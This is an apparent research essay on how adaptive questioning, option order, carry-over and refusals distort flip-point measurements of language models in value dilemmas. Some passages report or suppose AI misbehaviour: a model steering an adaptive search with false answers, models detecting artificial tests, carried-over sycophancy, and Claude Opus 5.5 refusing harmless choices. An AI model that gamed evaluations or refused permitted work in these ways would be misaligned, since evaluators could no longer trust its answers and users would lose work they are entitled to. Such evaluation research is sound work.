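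Adaptive questioning has worked on language models in tests of knowledge. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's medical ability after each answer, then picks the unused question that is most informative at that estimate. One version stops when the standard error falls below a set limit. This approach resembles the psi method, but it uses questions with correct answers and known difficulty, so its success doesn't show that models' value choices follow a stable curve.

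A direct test would be easy with the token ladder that Mikaelson and colleagues used. An experimenter could run repeated staircases on Claude Opus 5, which switches gradually, and on GPT-5.6 Sol, which switches sharply, and compare the results with the flip points estimated from 50 answers at every rung.

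## How one question affects the next

The calculations for the invented model have so far assumed that its answer at one stake doesn't affect its answer at the next. That assumption can fail in three ways. A chooser may remember earlier questions and answers and adjust to them. It may see the whole list at once and judge each row against the others. And in a titration, each answer determines the next stake, so an early chance answer affects the rest of the search even if the chooser remembers nothing.

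The way an experimenter asks determines which of these can happen:

| Way of asking | Earlier answers in view | Whole list in view | Earlier answers set the next stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price list, each row in a fresh context | no | no | no |
| Price list, row by row in one conversation | yes | only the rows so far | no |
| Price list, all rows in one prompt | yes, within the same reply | yes | no |
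| Titration, each question in a fresh context | no | no | yes |
| Titration in one conversation | yes | only the stakes so far | yes |

### Rising and falling series

One sign of memory is a flip point that depends on the direction of the questions. Hysteresis is the gap between the flip points of a rising and a falling series:

H = s(rising) − s(falling).

The gap is positive if the model tends to stick with its earlier choice. A rising series begins with small losses, at which the model keeps the secret, so sticking with that choice means it switches at a higher stake. A falling series begins with large losses, at which the model discloses the secret, so sticking with that choice means it switches at a lower stake. The gap is negative if the model judges each loss against the earlier ones, for instance because a loss of $10,000 looks large after a run of small ones.

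Suppose the invented model answers each series of questions in one conversation and tends to repeat its previous answer. A previous "disclose" adds 0.5 to the log odds of disclosing, and a previous "keep" subtracts 0.5. Its flip point is then about $20,000 right after a "keep" and $12,600 right after a "disclose". On a ladder from $1,000 to $251,000 with steps of 0.2 in s, the rising series would give a flip point of about $17,800 and the falling series about $14,100. This gap is 0.10 on the s scale, half the distance between $12,600 and $20,000, because many of the rising conversations already contain a "disclose" near the flip point, which makes another "disclose" more likely.

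A test for hysteresis could run as follows:

1. Ask every rung from the lowest to the highest in one conversation, without stopping when the answer changes. Repeat this in several new conversations.
2. Do the same from the highest rung to the lowest.
3. For each direction, calculate the share of "disclose" answers at each rung, fit a choice curve and find its flip point. The difference is H.
4. Shuffle the labels "rising" and "falling" among the conversations and calculate H again for each arrangement. The p-value is the share of arrangements with a gap at least as large as the real one.

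The permutation test has to shuffle direction labels between whole conversations, because answers within a conversation are not independent. Five conversations in each direction give 252 arrangements of the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. With three in each direction, the smallest possible p-value is 10%, which is too coarse to be useful.

Stopping at the first change would spoil the test. If the invented model has no memory, a rising series that stops at the first "disclose" gives an average flip point of about $10,900, and a falling series that stops at the first "keep" gives about $23,000. Both figures use the midpoint between the last two stakes in each series, averaged on the s scale. The apparent hysteresis of −0.32 comes entirely from stopping too early.

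If the gap between the flip points of a rising and a falling series is real, it could come from the earlier stakes, the earlier answers or both, because the two series differ in both. An experimenter can separate these causes by writing the history by hand. The history combines one earlier question, at a low or high stake, with an answer of "keep" or "disclose", and the model answers only the next question. Asking that next question in a fresh context as well shows whether the added history moves the flip point.

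### Starting points in research on people

Economists often estimate the value of a public good, such as a protected wetland, by asking people whether they would pay a given price for it. One yes or no reveals little about the most a person would pay, so many surveys add a second question, with a higher price after a yes and a lower one after a no. This double-bounded format is in effect a two-question titration. It places each person's maximum in one of four ranges instead of two, so it needs fewer respondents for the same precision.

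The gain from asking a second question depends on people answering both questions from the same underlying value. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* drops that assumption and finds that the values behind the two answers are highly correlated but not identical. Treating them as identical can severely distort the estimate.

One explanation is starting-point bias, in which the first price shifts the value that a person then reports. Herriges and Shogren (1996), in *Starting Point Bias in Dichotomous Choice Valuation with Follow-Up Questioning*, modelled this effect, simulated the error it could cause and applied the model to survey data from north-central Iowa. A simple way to write such a bias is

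v′ = (1 − γ)v + γB,

where v is the original value, B is the first price and γ is the weight that the first price gets. Suppose someone would pay $62 for a wetland, and γ is 0.2. They accept a first price of $30, which lowers their value to $55.60, and then refuse $60. An analyst who trusts both answers would put their value between $30 and $60, and the original $62 lies outside that range.

Lechner, Rozan and Laisney (2003), in *A model of the anchoring effect in dichotomous choice valuation with follow-up*, assume instead that people revise their value as soon as they see the first price, before they answer. If so, discarding the follow-up question doesn't remove the bias, because the first answer is already biased.

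The starting point can also bias answers in a longer series of questions, such as a bidding game, in which an interviewer raises or lowers a price until the person's answer changes. *Starting point bias in contingent valuation bidding games* found this bias in all three bidding-game studies it examined, which covered scenic beauty along the Wisconsin River, a special deer hunt and marine recreation.

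The same formula can estimate how much the opening question might distort the result in a value dilemma. If the first stake had a weight of 0.2 on the s scale for the invented model, opening the conversation with a loss of $1 million would move the flip point from $15,850 to about $36,300. Opening with $100 would move it to about $5,750. The two titrations could therefore give results that differ by a factor of more than six, even if neither contained an unlikely answer.

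A follow-up question can also change what a person thinks the question is about. They may take the first price as the real cost of protecting the wetland, but a second price shows them that the number can change. A language model asked both questions in one conversation gets the same clue when the stranger's loss changes from $10,000 to $316,000 and the rest of the wording stays the same.

### When the search procedure changes the answer

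Comparing two search procedures on the same question shows the combined effect of memory and the choice of stakes. Lenert, Cher and colleagues (1998) made this comparison in a randomised trial with paid, healthy volunteers, reported in *The Effect of Search Procedures on Utility Elicitations*. A computer program described life with symptoms of Gaucher's disease, such as severe anaemia or chronic bone pain, and searched for the value each volunteer put on it. On the usual scale for these values, 0 is death and 1 is full health.

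The program used two kinds of trade, the time trade-off and the standard gamble. In a time trade-off, people choose between a longer life with the illness and a shorter one in full health. In a standard gamble, they choose between the illness for certain and a treatment that could cure or kill them. Lenert and colleagues compared titration with a "ping-pong" search for both trades. In health economics, titration usually means moving in steps from one end of the scale, while a ping-pong search alternates between high and low offers.

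Average values were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration. In a time trade-off over ten years, 0.10 is worth one year of healthy life. The effects of the search and the type of trade added up, so the value of a single health state could differ by as much as 0.28. The values from the different searches did not converge when the volunteers repeated the test two and three weeks later. Lenert and colleagues concluded that the process of asking strongly influences such values and may create them.

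The trial clearly shows that results from the two searches are not interchangeable, but the averages don't establish that asking creates the values. Stopping at the first change shifts the result even when preferences are fixed. If the titration started from the top of the scale, chance answers would have raised its average, and would raise it again each time the trial was repeated.

Research on delayed rewards has found smaller differences. In *Within-Subject Comparison of Degree of Delay Discounting*, Rodzon, Berry and Odum (2010) used two procedures to have the same people choose between a hypothetical $100 later and smaller sums immediately. One procedure adjusted the immediate sum after each answer, and the other used a fixed sequence. Later researchers cite the experiment among those in which different procedures gave similar measures of impulsive choice.

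The effect of context seems to depend on which quantity the search adjusts. The thesis *Temporal Discounting* compared adjusting tasks with a fully randomised version of the same choices in three experiments. When the task adjusted the delay or the later sum, people's values depended to some degree on how it presented the choices. Adjusting the immediate sum produced no such effect, and the thesis recommends it as the most reliable version. The five-question task of Koffarnus and Bickel varies the delay, so it may be sensitive to context.

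Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues compared three methods in *How to measure time preferences* (2013), using gains and losses at delays of up to 50 years: asking people to state an equivalent amount, a fixed sequence of choices and a dynamic staircase. Asking for an amount gave people fewer hints about the answer researchers expected, presumably because they saw no range of offers. The two choice methods better predicted behaviour outside the study, such as smoking and paying off credit card debt. The staircase had no consistent advantage over the fixed sequence.

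### Answers that buy better offers

People may also answer strategically when they know how a search works. In an economics experiment, subjects usually receive what they chose in at least one question, so they can gain from a false answer if it leads to better later offers.

Echenique and Prasad (2019) analyse this problem in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*. In one of their examples, an experimenter offers a person a gradually rising sure payment in place of a lottery and stops when the person accepts. A random draw then decides which of the questions counts, so the person gains by waiting beyond the point of indifference.

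Suppose the lottery pays $10 or nothing on a coin toss, the offers rise from $1 in steps of $1, and the person cares only about the average payoff. Their true indifference point is $5. Accepting at $6 gives them a one-in-six chance of receiving $6 and otherwise the lottery, for an average of $5.17. Waiting until $9 raises the average to $5.44. The experimenter would therefore record a flip point far above $5 for a risk-neutral person.

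Bisection makes the manipulation quicker. Anyone who refuses $5, $7.50 and $8.75 gets a fourth offer of about $9.38. In designs where only the last question counts, a respondent who would have accepted $5 can refuse the first three offers without losing anything and almost double the payment.

Echenique and Prasad offer two remedies. For the rising series, they show that under mild assumptions a strategic respondent stops at a different point for each true indifference point, so the experimenter can infer the indifference point from the stopping point. For binary search, they construct a payment rule that depends only on the final decision and makes honest answers optimal. The number of questions still grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. A complete fixed list avoids the problem because no answer changes a later offer.

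A language model answering hypothetical questions receives no payment, so the analysis doesn't carry over directly. The model would have to detect the search and choose answers that lead to particular later questions or a particular final result. If it did, it could easily steer a titration run in one conversation. One false "keep" at $10,000 removes all lower amounts from a bisection search, whereas on a fixed ladder it changes only one row and stands out if the rows around it have the opposite answer.

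### Choices inside a list

Even without any adjustment, a question can get a different answer inside a list than alone. Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland (2018), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, tested this with 571 online workers. The main choice was between $3 for sure and an 80% chance of $4. Some people faced this choice outside a list, while others faced it as row 11 of a 26-row list in which the chance of winning $4 fell from 100% to 50% and the $3 stayed fixed.

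The share of people who took the gamble was 23% outside the list and 45% inside it (p < 0.001). Freeman and colleagues ran the same comparison with both chances halved, so people chose between a 50% chance of $3 and a 40% chance of $4. The share who took the riskier option rose from 30% to 38%. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), but the result doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

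Their explanation starts from the certainty effect, people's tendency to give extra weight to a guaranteed outcome. A random draw picked which row of the list counted. In a list with only two rows, a person who takes a 90% chance of $4 in one row already has a 5% chance of leaving with nothing, because each row has a 50% chance of counting. Choosing $3 in the other row can no longer guarantee a payment, so the safe option loses the added appeal of certainty. This doesn't happen when both options are risky from the start, because neither was guaranteed.

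Freeman and colleagues recommend adding a control group that makes a single choice, to reveal any bias from the list. This control is easy to run with a language model, because the experimenter can send the same row to the same model with and without the rest of the list.

Mikaelson and colleagues presented the token ladder's eleven sure amounts to each model in two ways, all together and each in a separate context. Claude Opus 5's flip point differed by 1.459 tokens between the two. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, the difference was zero.

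For Opus 5, this had the largest effect of any change in the test, larger than reordering the options or any of dozens of rewordings. The effect also exceeded the 1.1-token shift in Opus 5's flip point when it decided for a human instead of for itself. An experimenter who measured one beneficiary with a joint list and the other with separate questions could therefore mistake a difference in format for a difference in how Opus 5 treats people. The study's text describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the other three models, but in the study's own table, where higher numbers mean larger shifts, Opus 5 has the highest number in every column.

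The other three models showed a difference of zero because they switched between the same two rungs in both conditions. Their switch points may still have shifted between those rungs, but the ladder could not have detected it.

The flip points of older OpenAI models consistently moved closer to risk neutrality when the models saw the rows together. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that a joint list makes average payoffs easier to calculate and compare, and point out that asking the models to reason before answering had a similar effect.

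The range of the list could also explain the result. The sure amounts run from 5 to 15 tokens, so the middle of the list is 10, which is also the gamble's average payoff. A model that switched halfway down the list would look almost perfectly risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues used separate questions in their main tests partly to keep models from using the range as a reference in this way. A list from 2 to 12 tokens would distinguish the two explanations, because a model that calculates averages would still switch near 10, while one that relies on the middle would switch near 7.

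### How a model's own answers carry over

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated the effect of a single earlier answer on the next one. The study used 22 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and 3,600 pairs of yes-or-no questions about 120 subjects. In a typical conversation, Armstrong asked whether chess is a sport, supplied "Yes" or "No" as the model's own reply, then asked a different question about chess. The two versions of each conversation differed in only one token, so that token must have caused any change in the next answer.

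Armstrong calls the change the coupling:

κ = log odds of "yes" after a first "Yes" − log odds of "yes" after a first "No".

A positive coupling makes the second answer more likely to match the first, and a negative coupling makes it less likely. If the coupling between successive answers is κ and the choice curve has spread b, the flip point after a "disclose" answer and the flip point after a "keep" answer differ by bκ. In the hysteresis example above, the coupling is 1 and the spread is 0.2, which gives the gap between $12,600 and $20,000. With the same coupling, a model with a smaller spread would show a smaller gap.

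The coupling has a common source inside each model. Answering "Yes" or "No" shifts the model's internal state in a particular direction, and the more similar this direction was for two questions, the more positive their coupling tended to be (rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85). Removing one shared direction from the internal states left at most 17% of the effect in every model. Two versions of a dilemma that differ only in the stake should have very similar directions, so a model should tend to repeat its earlier answer. However, Armstrong did not test graded stakes, and the sign of the effect can change. In one small Qwen model, changing only the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed how the model used the earlier answer.

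The strength of carry-over also depends on the kind of behaviour. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) kept a question fixed and varied what Llama 3.1 had done in the previous turn. The model tended to repeat refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but hallucinations (invented facts) carried over much less. Keeping a secret is closer to a refusal than to a factual error, so there is reason to expect carry-over in value dilemmas.

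*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) examined maths problems that a user reveals piece by piece. Models often lost track because of their own earlier replies, for instance when a detail they had invented in one turn led to errors in later ones. Deleting those replies let some of the models recover. In a test of flip points, deleting the model's earlier answers but keeping the earlier stakes would show which of the two causes the carry-over.

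Asking questions in one session does not always shift a model's answers in a consistent direction. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) put questions about healthcare decisions to 19 model configurations, first in one session and then in separate prompts. In the session, a model's rating of a patient's responsibility could have influenced how it later allocated treatment, and a scenario about smoking could have influenced one about alcohol. Between the two formats, average scores rose for some questions and fell for others, with no consistent direction for any model, and the study concludes that the shared session did not create its main findings. Such shifts may cancel out in a broad comparison of models and people, but a flip point is measured on a single dilemma, so there are no shifts on other questions to offset an error.

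### What a fresh context removes

The usual remedy for order effects in language models is to ask every question in a fresh context. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The model's answer depends only on its weights (the numbers it learned in training), its settings, the text in its context and random draws.
2. A fresh context contains nothing from earlier questions or answers.
3. The weights and settings stay the same throughout the test.
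4. The random draws for one question are independent of those for the others.

The probability of disclosing at a given stake is therefore the same whatever the experimenter asked before. No experiment on people can achieve this, because people can't forget earlier questions on request.

Each premise can fail in practice. On some systems, other queries that the computer processes at the same time slightly change the model's arithmetic, and Armstrong chose a number format that avoids this. Chat products with a memory feature and agents that read their old notes carry information into new conversations. A provider may update a model during a test without changing its name. Reusing a random seed can make repeated answers identical. Using a fixed model version, no memory and varying seeds avoids most of these problems.

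The conclusion is also limited to the answer at a given stake. In a titration, earlier answers still decide which stakes come up, so the trapped bisection search would have gone wrong in the same way even with a fresh context for every question. Only a design that fixes its stakes in advance removes both kinds of dependence.

Even a prompt shown alone can reveal that it is part of a test. The token question in the study by Mikaelson and colleagues describes the task as a choice game. The dollar question in the same study mentions "a set of sure options" but shows only one, so a model can infer that other amounts exist and may guess their range, although the stated aim was to give no sign of a series. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers to hypothetical questions may be especially unreliable when a model can detect an artificial test.

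The token prompt had 31 versions, most of which added a single remark. Some remarks described the occasion, such as an AI safety evaluation or a gambling simulation. Others claimed, in a fresh context with no earlier choices, that the model had chosen the certain or the uncertain option last time and that it had worked out well. With the most variable fifth of the results excluded, Opus 5's flip point ranged over 0.907 tokens, while those of the other three models moved by at most 0.001. These figures pool the remarks about tests and past choices with others about money, audiences and the day of the week, so they don't show which kind of remark moved Opus 5's flip point.

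Finally, a flip point measured in fresh contexts may not hold in ordinary use, where a dilemma often comes up in the middle of a long conversation. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) varied the topic and length of the preceding conversation and found that models' performance on knowledge questions could deteriorate. It concludes that single-question tests are not a valid substitute for multi-turn tests. An experimenter can allow for this by asking each question in a separate copy of the same prepared conversation. The model then has a realistic history, but its answer at one stake cannot influence its answer at another. Repeating the ladder with a few different histories would show how much the flip point depends on them.

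## When there is no single flip point

A search can end with a plausible number even if the model has no flip point, or has several. The table shows what the three designs would report for four altered versions of the invented model. The stakes run from $10 to $10 million, the ladder multiplies the loss by ten at each rung, and the two options appear in each order equally often.

| Altered model | Ladder | Bisection | Staircase from $1 million |
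|---|---|---|---|
| Never discloses | "keep" on all seven rungs | $10 million | climbs to its limit |
| Picks the option listed first if the loss is between $5,000 and $50,000 | an even split at $10,000, so a flip point of $10,000 | a different amount in that zone on each run | wanders through that zone |
| Discloses only if the loss is between $5,000 and $500,000 | "disclose" on two rungs, "keep" on the others | $5,000 | climbs to its limit |
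| Refuses 60% of questions, and the program records "keep" | disclosures level off at 40% | anywhere from about $10,000 to $10 million | drifts up to its limit |

### No flip within the range

A model that keeps the secret at every tested stake may treat confidentiality as absolute, or it may flip at an untested stake. Testing a finite range of stakes can't distinguish these explanations. If the model keeps the secret in all 50 answers at $10 million, the experimenter can conclude with 95% confidence only that it discloses the secret less than 6% of the time at that stake.

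The model may also react to a word in the prompt and ignore the amount, which complicates a series of studies that began in 2024. The first, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024), tested nine models on a simple game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and the prompt tells it to maximise points. In one version, picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain". In another, picking 2 brings pleasure. The intensity ran from 1 to 10, or through eight labels from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" (for pleasure, "exhilarating"). Each model answered 50 times at each level.

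On the number scale for pain, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly took the three points at low intensities and mostly gave them up at high ones. On the label scale, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R+ clearly switched. GPT-4o also gave up points for pleasure once the number was high enough, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. These models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

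Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every intensity. In a control without pain or pleasure, each of the nine models picked 3 in all 50 runs, so these two changed their choice somewhere between no mention of pain and the lowest pain on the scale. They may have had a very low flip point, or the word "pain" may have been enough to change their choice. A pain prompt with an intensity of zero would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

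Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, found the same pattern in Gemma-2-9B-it, a small open model. It avoided the painful option almost completely, whether the prompt gave the intensity as a number or a label. Yet a linear formula could recover the stated intensity from the model's internal activity. Shifting that activity from the average for pain prompts towards the average for pleasure prompts also changed how strongly the model favoured 2 over 3. They fitted and scored the formula on the same prompts, so it may not work on others. Still, a model's internal activity can reflect a stake that has no visible effect on its choice. If the provider makes answer probabilities available, the experimenter can check whether the log odds change with the stake even when the choice does not.

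*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) kept the game but replaced pleasure with free time and pain with consequences specific to AI systems: reduced GPU capacity, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown and deletion of the model's weights. The scale ran from 0 to 10, with 0 meant as a control in which the consequence did not occur. Eight models answered 50 times at each level.

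Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off. The study reports 15 with a flip point inside the scale, although its regression table contains 16. The table also has seven combinations in which the choice clearly depended on the level but the fitted flip point lay outside the scale.

Four of those seven flip points are above 10. GPT-5's fitted value for reduced GPU capacity is 16.4, but this is an extrapolation, because the model still took the points most of the time at the worst reduction on the scale. The data show only that this flip point is above 10.

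The other three fitted flip points are below zero. GPT-4o's for shutdown is −5.6, but a shutdown can't have a negative length. The fitted curve implies that GPT-4o picked 3 only about 10% of the time at level 0, where the prompt described the shutdown time as zero. GPT-4o was therefore reacting mainly to the mention of a shutdown, and a bisection search between 0 and 10 would have converged on zero without revealing why.

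A flip at the edge of a scale also needs careful interpretation. In the deletion prompt, each level added ten percentage points of risk. Claude Opus 4.1 took the three points when the risk was zero and never took them at 10% or more. The fitted flip point is level 0.5, or a 5% risk, but that is just the midpoint of the untested range between 0% and 10%. The model might give up the three points to avoid a risk of one in a million, or it might accept any risk up to 9%. Adding levels at 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% would narrow the range.

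The position of the flip also affected how *Beyond Mimicry* graded the models. One of its measures, an effect size, compares choices at levels 0 to 5 with choices at levels 6 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the points at a 40% risk of deletion to never taking them at 50%, and its effect size was 2.89. Opus 4.1 switched just as completely between 0 and 10%, but its effect size was only 0.58, because its choices at five of the six lower levels already looked like those at the higher levels.

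Only one of the 48 combinations, Gemini 2.5 Pro on restricted capabilities, met the study's standard for a smooth trade-off. Even that result is uncertain, because the prompt describes the ends of the restriction scale as "no shutdown time" and "the longest shutdown imaginable", apparently through a copying error.

### A flip point for each option order

Position bias usually moves a flip point. If the bias is strong enough, the order of the options determines the answer over a range of stakes. Suppose the invented model has a spread of 0.05, and listing an option first adds 10 to the log odds of choosing it. The flip point is then s = 3.7 ($5,010) with disclosure listed first and s = 4.7 ($50,100) with disclosure listed second. Between these stakes, the model always picks the first option. An experimenter who balances the two orders and pools the answers will see "disclose" half the time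 throughout this range.

Pooled across both orders, the answers look like those of a gradual chooser. On a fine ladder, a fitted logistic curve would have the right midpoint, $15,850, but its spread would be about 0.28, more than five times the true spread. Separating the answers by order reveals the position bias. At $15,850, this model discloses every time in one order and never in the other, whereas a gradual chooser without position bias would split evenly in both.

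In the audit of shopping models, Buecheler and colleagues found separate flip points for the two positions with GPT-4o:

| Sentence added to the headphones | Flip point if listed first | Flip point if listed second | Pooled flip point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by audio experts | 25.7% | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Bestseller, over 10,000 customers | 16.2% | 10.1% | 12.9% |
| Only a few left in stock | 6.1% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
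| Chosen by over 1,000 customers | 7.1% | 0% or less | 1.3% |

The pooled flip point can differ from the average of the two orders' flip points. For the product with few left in stock, the average is 3.5%, but the pooled flip point is 1.6%. Pooled answers reach 50% where the share in one order is as far above 50% as the share in the other is below it. That point lies midway between the two flip points only if both curves have the same shape.

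If the pooled share stays at exactly one half over a whole zone, the estimate depends on an arbitrary rule. The first-crossing rule that Buecheler and colleagues used would pick the near edge of the zone, which is about $5,000 for the version of the invented model with two flip points. A fitted curve would give $15,850.

### Indifference or a hidden bias?

Researchers disagree about what such a zone means. In an appendix to *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report that, over a range of stakes, GPT-4o picked whichever option came first. They interpret this as indifference. On this view, a model that must choose but prefers neither option can break the tie by always picking the first, which is as good as tossing a coin. Averaging the two orders then gives 50%, the right figure for an indifferent model.

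A 50% split can also hide a preference. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas, each 20 times with the options in one order and 20 times with the labels swapped. In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" all 40 times. It therefore chose each value exactly half the time, and pooling the answers would make it look perfectly balanced.

They call a dilemma position-locked if the model's most common answer letter is the same in both orders. A model that tossed a fair coin would also meet this definition fairly often. In 20 tosses, the chance of a tie is 17.6%, so each letter has a 41.2% chance of winning the majority. The chance that the same letter wins in both orders is

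2 × 0.412² = 0.339.

Chance alone would therefore make about a third of the dilemmas look locked. Opus 4.8 was locked on 11 of 18 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on all 18, both more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which chance could explain.

Won and colleagues then sent the same dilemmas to the models in other ways:

| Model | Locked through a command-line client | Locked through the provider's interface | Locked with reasoning enabled |
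|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | not measurable | 22% |

If position-locking always meant indifference, then Opus 4.8 would have been indifferent in one piece of software and not in another. The model did not reason in either of the first two columns, so deliberation cannot have created the preferences that appeared. Won and colleagues claim only that the locked answers are weak evidence of the model's values, not that the answers with reasoning show its true values. Their dilemmas had no graded stakes, so they could not test whether a zone around a flip point would shrink in the same way.

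The shopping audit's test of price sensitivity provides more direct evidence of bias. When the two products differed only in price, GPT-4o mini favoured the first until it cost 14% more than the second. The models that responded strongly to price stopped favouring the first product at premiums of 3.2% or less, while Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B still favoured it at a premium of 80%. Indifference could explain why a model picks the first of two identical products at the same price, but not why it picks the first when that one is more expensive, unless price has very little effect on its choices.

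Both explanations can be true of the same model at different stakes, and answer probabilities can help distinguish them. In the example with two flip points, the log odds of disclosure at s = 4.0 are 6 with disclosure first and −14 with disclosure second, averaging −4. At s = 4.4, they are 14 and −6, averaging 4. The average rises with the stake, so the model still weighs the loss inside the zone. It crosses zero at 4.2, which estimates the model's indifference point. If the averages stayed near zero across the zone, the model would be treating those stakes alike. Without the probabilities, the experimenter can report both flip points but cannot tell where between them the indifference point lies.

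### More than one change of choice

A model may have a sensible reason to change its choice twice. It might keep a secret when the loss is small, disclose it when the loss is serious, and keep it again when the loss is so large that the story looks like a scam. For example, the model in the third row of the first table discloses only if the loss is between $5,000 and $500,000.

An experimenter can see the pattern by looking at the answers on each rung of the ladder. A fitted logistic curve hides it, because the curve can only rise or only fall. Fitted to the seven answers in the table, the curve would put the flip point at about $2 billion, although the model already discloses at $10,000. The software that Mikaelson and colleagues used for their token ladder limits every estimate to the tested range, so here it would report $10 million unless a separate check rejected the curve.

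Mikaelson and colleagues withheld a flip point estimate for Qwen3-8B because the model's choices did not change steadily in one direction. In this test, the number of tokens determined how strongly another AI's answers would be steered. The estimated flip point moved by 4.12 tokens, the largest raw shift in that part of the study. In a comparison of seven model families, 16 results from the older models failed the quality checks, compared with six from the newer ones.

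A bisection search finds at most one of the changes, and the starting range determines which one, if any. If the range is $10 to $10 million, the first question is at $10,000. The model discloses the secret, so the search moves down to $5,000. If the range is $1,000 to $1 billion, the first question is at $1 million. The model keeps the secret there and at every higher stake, so the search ends at $1 billion.

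A staircase can settle only where disclosure becomes more common as the loss grows. Near $500,000, disclosure becomes less common, so the staircase moves away from that amount. Just above it, the model keeps the secret and the staircase raises the loss, while just below it, the model discloses and the staircase lowers the loss. Two staircases that start at opposite ends of the range would reveal the problem, because one would settle near $5,000 and the other would climb to its limit.

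Sampling error can also produce a dip, so with 50 answers per rung, a dip of less than 20 percentage points is weak evidence of a real second change. *Beyond Mimicry* used a much stricter rule for stability and classified 22 of its 48 combinations as unstable. Under that rule, one stray answer in the wrong direction could make a curve that fell from 100% to 0% count as unstable, so some of the 22 may have changed only once.

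The scale can also make a model's choice appear to flip a second time. With the label scale, Command R+ gave up points to avoid severe pain but went back to taking them when the pain was "excruciating". It didn't do this with the numerical scale, so the label is a more likely cause than a change in how the model weighs pain. Keeling and colleagues also saw models treat "extremely mild" as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely". Repeating the test with a numerical scale or different labels shows whether the second flip depends on the wording.

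### Refusals

A program that checks only whether the model disclosed will record a refusal as "keep", although it is neither "keep" nor "disclose". Suppose the invented model, with its usual spread of 0.2, refuses 20% of questions at every stake. Counting refusals as "keep" makes them act as one-sided lapses and raises the model's flip point from $15,850 to about $20,000, while counting them as "disclose" lowers it to about $12,500. Leaving them out gives the original $15,850, but only if refusals are equally likely whichever way the model would have answered.

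Counting all refusals as "keep", and then all as "disclose", gives a range for the flip point that holds without that assumption, but the range widens quickly as refusals increase. If the model refuses 60% of the time, the disclosure rate never exceeds 40% under the first count and never falls below 60% under the second, so the flip point could be anywhere on the scale or might not exist.

Refusals can also depend on the stake. In the pain game, Claude 3 Opus picked 2 every time it played, but it refused to play 2% of the time when the pain was labelled "intense", 14% for "very intense", 78% for "extremely intense" and 8% for "excruciating". Keeling and colleagues recorded refusals as a separate response, then combined them with the other choices that gave up points. This didn't affect the result for Claude 3 Opus, because it never picked 3. A model with the same refusal rates that picked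 3 whenever it played would have appeared to switch at "extremely intense" and back at "excruciating".

Refusals remain a problem with current models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Mikaelson and colleagues gave it their full set of gambles but excluded it from the main analysis because it refused so often. When it had to choose tokens for itself, it refused every time, even when the tokens had no consequence. When it chose for a human, it refused 69% of the time. In the realistic scenarios, it refused 70% of calls about AI systems and 33% of calls about human affairs. On the same prompts, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 refused none of nearly 36,000 calls.

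One scenario concerned how many decisions an AI system could make without human review. The model could accept a fixed number or gamble on a larger one. Opus 5.5 refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. The stakes and the meaning of the choice were the same in both orders, so the wording seems to have triggered the refusals. Mikaelson and colleagues could not investigate further because the refusals came from a safety filter that returned no explanation.

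Such a difference defeats the purpose of balancing the option order. With 25 calls in each order, an experimenter would get about 25 answers with the sure option first and three with the gamble first. About 90% of the usable answers would come from one order, so balancing would remove little of any position bias. Resending refused calls in random order wouldn't help, because most of the new answers would come from the same order.

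Adaptive searches handle refusals especially badly, because each answer determines the next stake. If refusals count as "keep", each one pushes the search towards higher stakes. If the model refuses more often at higher stakes, a staircase keeps moving to stakes where it gets fewer answers. It is safer to pause the search and ask the same question with the options in the other order, as long as the experimenter records the refusal.

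The wording of a scenario can prevent some refusals. Won and colleagues wrote their dilemmas so that the decision clearly belonged to the person or system making it and no law, contract or safety rule dictated the answer. In the example of the secret, the experimenter could state in the prompt that the model has the authority to disclose it and that neither choice would break the law. This changes the dilemma slightly, so the experimenter has to use the same wording at every level of the stakes.

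### Checks before and after a search

Testing both ends of the range before starting a search catches three of the four problems in the first table. A model that never discloses gives the same answer at both ends, and so does one that discloses only in the middle. Frequent refusals are also visible at once. Ten answers at each end, five in each order, are enough to reveal a gross failure. Adding a question with a loss of $0 shows whether the model responds to the amount or only to the words around it.

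Checks at only the two ends of the range miss a zone in the middle where the model's choice depends on the order of the options, because the model answers consistently at both ends. They also miss a choice that flips three times, since the answers at the two ends still differ, as they would with a single flip. Testing a few rungs in between, and reporting the answers separately for each option order, would reveal both problems.

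If the two orders give different answers, the experimenter should run a separate search for each. Two bisection searches or two staircases would find the edges of the zone, at $5,000 and $50,000 in the example, with twice as many queries. The experimenter should also vary the answer letters independently of the order. A model may favour the first option or the letter "A", and an experimenter who always labels the first option "A" can't tell which.

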